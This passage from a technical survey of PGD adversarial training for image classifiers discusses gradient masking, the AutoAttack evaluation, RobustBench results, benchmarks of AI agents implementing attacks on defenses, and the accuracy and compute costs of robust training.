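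There is less evidence on whether multi-step training can collapse in the same way. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that FGSM training tends to make the perturbation work like a trigger that the network recognizes, and that PGD training does not. It attributes this difference to FGSM's single step, which restricts the directions an attack can take. The paper's measurements only partly support this explanation, since FGSM's perturbations within a class were less alike than PGD's.

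*SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as occurring "more prevalently" in one-step training, which does not rule it out in multi-step training. *ZeroGrad* (2021) mentions that training on two-step PGD sometimes ended in poor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when ε was doubled to 16/255, which may be an example. Two steps may be too few for a ball that large. These papers use multi-step training mainly as a comparison, so they do not establish how many steps are enough.

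### Thermometer encoding with adversarial training

An attack with many steps can still be weak if its gradients are poor. Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, using Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), an attack they had designed for the encoded inputs. They trained on seven steps of LS-PGA, the same number that Mądry's group used with PGD. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, above the 47% that PGD adversarial training kept in the 2018 analysis.

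Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy with LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. The original paper already contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

In theory, this network and Mądry's solve the same min-max problem, but their training uses different attacks to approximate the inner maximum. Min-max training protects a network only if that attack is strong. LS-PGA, the attack used to train this network, missed most of the harmful changes, so training could reduce the loss on its examples without reducing the worst-case loss.

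### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger limit does not make attacks more successful.

An iterative attack that does worse than a single-step attack has probably become stuck. In Mądry and colleagues' results for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy falls from 56.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, to 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller network trained on ten-step PGD, where accuracy was 57.0% under FGSM, 49.1% after 20 steps of PGD and 47.5%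 after 100.

For the black-box test, Mądry's group made PGD examples on a separately trained copy of the network. The original network was 64.2% accurate on these examples, compared with 45.8% under white-box PGD. The transferred attack used seven steps, so it is fairer to compare it with seven-step white-box PGD, which left 50.0% accuracy, a gap of 14 points. This rules out the kind of masking seen in the thermometer network, but it is weaker evidence against subtler masking, because examples transfer poorly between PGD-trained networks in any case.

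Mądry and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the attack limit ε. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy fell as ε grew, as it should when gradients aren't masked, with a sharp drop on MNIST just beyond the training limit of 0.3. They published no results for attacks without a limit, so the evidence that such attacks would always succeed is indirect. But they point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image a uniform gray, which no classifier can label reliably.

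The hardest sign to check is whether random sampling finds errors on images where the gradient attack failed. The test draws perhaps 100,000 random points in the ball. Mądry's 100,000 restarts of PGD also began at random points, but the group recorded only the loss at the end of each run. A starting point with an unusually high loss would probably have led to an unusually high final loss, and no run ended with one. The restarts therefore cover most of what random sampling would have tested, but only for the few images in that experiment, not for the whole test set.

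Passing the test would prove little anyway, because random changes mostly cancel out. Take the linear classifier described earlier, with n = 3,072 input values and weights of equal size m. The worst change in the box shifts the score by 3,072·ε·m. A random change, drawn evenly from the box, shifts it by a typical amount of

ε · m · √(n/3) = 32 · ε · m

A typical random perturbation has an effect 96 times smaller than the worst case. Even the largest effect among 100,000 draws would be only a little over four times the typical one, or about a twentieth of the worst case. Random sampling can therefore expose severe masking, but a network can pass this test and still have many adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of signs of masked gradients may not capture every case.

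### Masking in the MNIST networks

The MNIST network shows that training against PGD can produce masked gradients, at least for attacks outside the training threat model. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter processes one pixel at a time and outputs zero unless the pixel passes a threshold.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain how this affects different attacks. The filters have the form

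ReLU(a · (x − 0.3)) or ReLU(a · (x − 0.7))

where a is a positive constant and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (black) or 1 (white). With ε = 0.3, an ℓ∞ attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither change crosses a threshold. The filters block the attack, and the robustness is real.

An ℓ2 attack limits the total change to an image but can concentrate much of it on a few pixels. Raising a black pixel to 0.8 would activate both kinds of filter. But each filter has zero slope at 0, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels are worth changing.

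Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design against ℓ∞ PGD and attacked it within an ℓ2 distance of 2. Its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions and no gradients. Under the ℓ∞ limit, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 91.1% accuracy compared with 98.5% for a gradient-free attack. The MIT group later revised its paper to say that PGD had overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness, possibly because of the threshold filters.

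Tramèr and Boneh added ℓ2 examples to the training set by attacking each MNIST image under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits and training on the strongest of the three results. The network still learned threshold filters. It kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, and 52.4% when the attacker could choose the best attack for each image. The network had masked its gradients against an attack it was trained on, although researchers had thought that training on a strong gradient attack would prevent this.

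*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found the same link between threshold filters and weakness to gradient-free attacks. It also tested a method that chooses among the distances at every step of the attack, instead of comparing three finished attacks. Networks trained this way had fewer threshold filters and resisted gradient-free attacks better.

CIFAR-10 networks do not seem to have this problem. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ1 limit, gradient attacks were far more effective than a gradient-free one. This is probably because pixels in color photographs take values across the whole range, so no fixed threshold can protect most of them.

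Training on ℓ2 examples alone also gave real robustness on MNIST. That network kept 74.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. Yet the ℓ∞-trained network, which had masked gradients, had a lower loss on ℓ2 PGD examples than the ℓ2-trained network. Training on ℓ2 examples therefore produced a robust network even though one with masked gradients would have met the training objective better. Tramèr and Boneh call this surprising and do not explain it.

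## Later attacks and the adoption of PGD adversarial training as the baseline, 2018 to 2026

Attacks published since 2017 have lowered the robust accuracy of the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network by three percentage points, from 47.04%. The 2017 paper reports 45.8%, but probably for a different network trained in the same way.

Later researchers attacked a network from a public contest, *cifar10 challenge*. In July 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited others to fool this CIFAR-10 network, whose parameters they kept secret until December. Their own 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8 reduced its accuracy to 47.04%. On unaltered images, the released network is 87.1% accurate, slightly below the 87.3% of the network in the paper.

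The lowest score so far comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. All the attacks below used the released network and the same limit:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, ten random restarts | 45.21% |
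| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

Random restarts alone account for more than half of the drop. The 45.8% and 44.04% figures come from different networks, so the 1.8-point difference between them does not measure the loss for either one. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the best-known figure.

### A gradient-free attack and an exact solver

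Attacks that follow gradients could all miss the same adversarial examples. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, therefore tried one that needs only the network's outputs. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) shifts every pixel value up or down at random by a small distance δ, then shifts every value the opposite way, and compares the results. If v is the list of random signs and J is the score the attacker wants to lower, the estimated gradient is

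g = v · [J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)] / 2δ

A single estimate is very noisy because all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change at once. If every true slope has size m, the estimate for any one value has a random error of about 55m from the other 3,071. Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates per step, which would cut this error to about 0.6m and usually give the right sign. Because SPSA measures the change in loss over a finite distance δ, it can also skip small ripples in the loss that would make the exact gradient misleading.

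SPSA worked well against defenses with masked gradients. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%, and a JPEG-compression defense's accuracy on ImageNet from 15% to 0%. A network that Uesato's team had trained with Mądry's method kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two of the 1,000 images tested. The team called this "far from conclusive", since another attack might still succeed on more images.

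An exact solver can rule out undiscovered adversarial examples, but only for very small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a solver called Reluplex, which treats a network as a set of linear equations and ReLU constraints. Given an image and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. By repeatedly narrowing the range of possible distances, the paper found the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within 0.001.

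They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units in the ordinary way, and a second copy by Mądry's method. For each of ten images, they used a solver to find the nearest example that each network would assign to each of the nine wrong classes. The solver finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. In these, adversarial training increased the average ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, about 4.2 times. No future attack can undo that gain, because the solver proved that no closer adversarial examples exist. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average. The average of 0.165 was also well below the limit of 0.3 that Mądry's group used for its larger MNIST network.

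The same test shows whether adversarial training had weakened gradient attacks. The solver's examples were closer to the original inputs than those of Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, by about 12% on the ordinary network and about 11% on the adversarially trained one. If training had masked the gradients, the gap should have been larger on the adversarially trained network. But in some cases the solver found an example 30% or 40% closer, and starting the attack from random nearby points did not help much. The agreement between random restarts that Mądry's group had relied on is therefore imperfect evidence that PGD has found the worst case.

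### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted researchers to be able to run AutoAttack without choosing any settings. The first of its four parts, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ε-ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and more often after that. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.

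The second part is Auto-PGD with a different loss. Cross-entropy can hide a network's weaknesses if the network is extremely confident. Suppose its three highest class scores are 10, 6 and 2, which gives the top class a probability of about 98%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decision, but the probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient to 0. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

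DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a version that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. The last, Square Attack, changes the image by random search and uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

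The separate scores can show how a defense fails. The table compares Mądry's released network with three later defenses. The first, from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, had very small cross-entropy gradients. The second, feature scattering, is a variant of adversarial training. The third, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero, so the network's predictions jump as the input changes.

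| Network | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

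The three gradient attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other on Mądry's network, and the gradient-free attack is weaker, as expected when gradients are informative. The gradient-free attack is by far the strongest on the k-winners-take-all network, where FAB finds no adversarial examples.

The group's MNIST network looks slightly less sound. Its accuracy was 88.6% under Square Attack and 90.6% under both versions of Auto-PGD, so the threshold filters described earlier may slightly hinder gradient attacks even under the ℓ∞ limit used in training.

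Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and found lower accuracy than reported for all but one. For 13, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the accuracy of Mądry's network fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Seven of the 25 networks tested in that setting had higher reported accuracy than Mądry's but scored lower under AutoAttack, so their apparent progress since 2017 came from weaker testing.

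### From contested defense to baseline

Attackers and defenders had meanwhile begun to agree on how to test defenses. In 2019 Carlini and Athalye wrote the guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with seven others, including Mądry and his co-author Dimitris Tsipras. Croce and Hein called the guidelines seminal, but found that even researchers trying to follow them could fail to test a defense properly.

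In another joint effort, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Almost no defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But many of the 2020 papers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the defense papers, and most were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better-chosen loss.

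This work used adversarial training as the baseline. Many of the papers claimed that combining their defense with adversarial training gave more robustness than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone, because the added defense obstructed the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way in 2018.

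The k-winners-take-all defense, one of the thirteen, is an extreme case. Longer runs of Square Attack and Auto-PGD later reduced its robust accuracy from the 18.5% in the table to 7.4%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that reduced accuracy to 0.16% on another network, which combined the defense with adversarial training. PGD training with standard layers would have kept accuracy above 40%.

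RobustBench made it routine to compare new defenses with a fixed reference, because its leaderboard includes Mądry's network. The organizers restrict which models may enter, to exclude defenses that only obstruct gradients. They run AutoAttack on each entry and welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness.

### What raised the score

As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%. Mądry's network was almost 30 points lower and ranked 79th of 99. The leading entries still use some form of adversarial training or add to a network trained that way.

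Some of the improvement comes from new loss functions. The best known, TRADES, is

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second measures how much the network's prediction changes for the adversarial image x′, and β sets the balance between the two. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) compared PGD adversarial training and TRADES on the same small network and measured 45.83% and 48.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively.

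More data had a larger effect. Two leaderboard entries from one paper use the same large architecture, which scored 65.9% with extra training images and 57.1% without them. Later entries use artificial images instead. A network trained with 20 million reached 67.3%, and a larger one trained with 50 million reached 70.7%. The current leader used 300 million and a still larger network.

Making the network larger, with no other change, helps less and less. In another set of entries, each trained with a million artificial images, the score rose from 60.7% to 64.2% with a much larger network, but only to 64.6% with the largest.

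Three highly ranked entries add a component to an adversarially trained network that is also on the leaderboard. Two use MeanSparse, an operator applied after training, and the third adds a block based on differential equations (a neural ODE):

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best-known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
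| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Each addition appears to help under AutoAttack but not under a better attack. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with the BPDA technique from 2018. For the neural ODE, it included adversarial examples made by attacking the original network.

Much larger errors are possible. A 2024 design put a front end before an adversarially trained network and scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, far above any leaderboard entry, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. In November 2024, researchers also broke *Ensemble everything everywhere*, another recent defense, which had obstructed gradients without removing adversarial examples. These cases support Croce and Hein's recommendation to use AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

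### Current practice and automated testing

*MemLoss* is a typical recent use of the baseline. Mahdi and colleagues trained networks on new adversarial examples and on ones saved from the previous pass through the data, then compared this method with PGD adversarial training and three of its variants. Adding their method to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.84% to 49.79%. They chose the best version of each network by its robustness on the test images, so a difference of about one point is hard to interpret.

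To check for gradient masking, they gave PGD more steps and more restarts. Going from 40 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%, and going from one start to 20 lowered it to 51.82%. They concluded that the gradients were not masked. But accuracy that barely changes under a stronger PGD attack can still overstate robustness. In their main comparison, accuracy was 52.97% under a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts and 49.79% under AutoAttack.

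Other measurements of an attack's progress can also mislead. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Networks trained on PGD examples with different limits had similar average loss curves and similarly steady gradients, even though their robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the first error distinguished them better.

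Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving language-model agents a paper describing a defense, along with its code, and asking for adversarial images that fool the defense. Scoring is automatic because it only requires running the defended classifier on the images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified versions written for teaching.

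The agent that did best on the published code broke 21% of those defenses and 54% of the simplified ones. Another, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the simplified versions but only 13% of the published ones. Giving the agents a paper that already described a successful attack did not help much. These scores date from March 2025, and newer models are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents could do by late 2026.

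AI agents can already implement attacks that someone has specified in advance. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), agents followed written instructions to code four security tests, including FGSM, for medical prediction models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs. Breaking a new defense is harder, because the agent also has to work out why the usual attack fails.

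### The costs of the method

PGD adversarial training increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. Mahdi and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without it on three datasets, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
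|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 84.2% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 54.9% | 21.0% |
| SVHN | 95.7% | 92.2% | 41.8% |

The 45.8% matches the 2017 figure by coincidence, since both the network and the attack differ. With ordinary training, robust accuracy was at most 0.1% on each of the three datasets.

PGD adversarial training also still takes several times more computation than standard training. Mahdi and colleagues used ten PGD steps per batch, three more than Mądry's group used in 2017. One-step methods need less computation but still risk catastrophic overfitting.

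The loss of accuracy on unaltered images can be reduced. The leading network on RobustBench classifies 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, about one percentage point less than the ordinary network listed there for comparison. But training it required 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's own training set.
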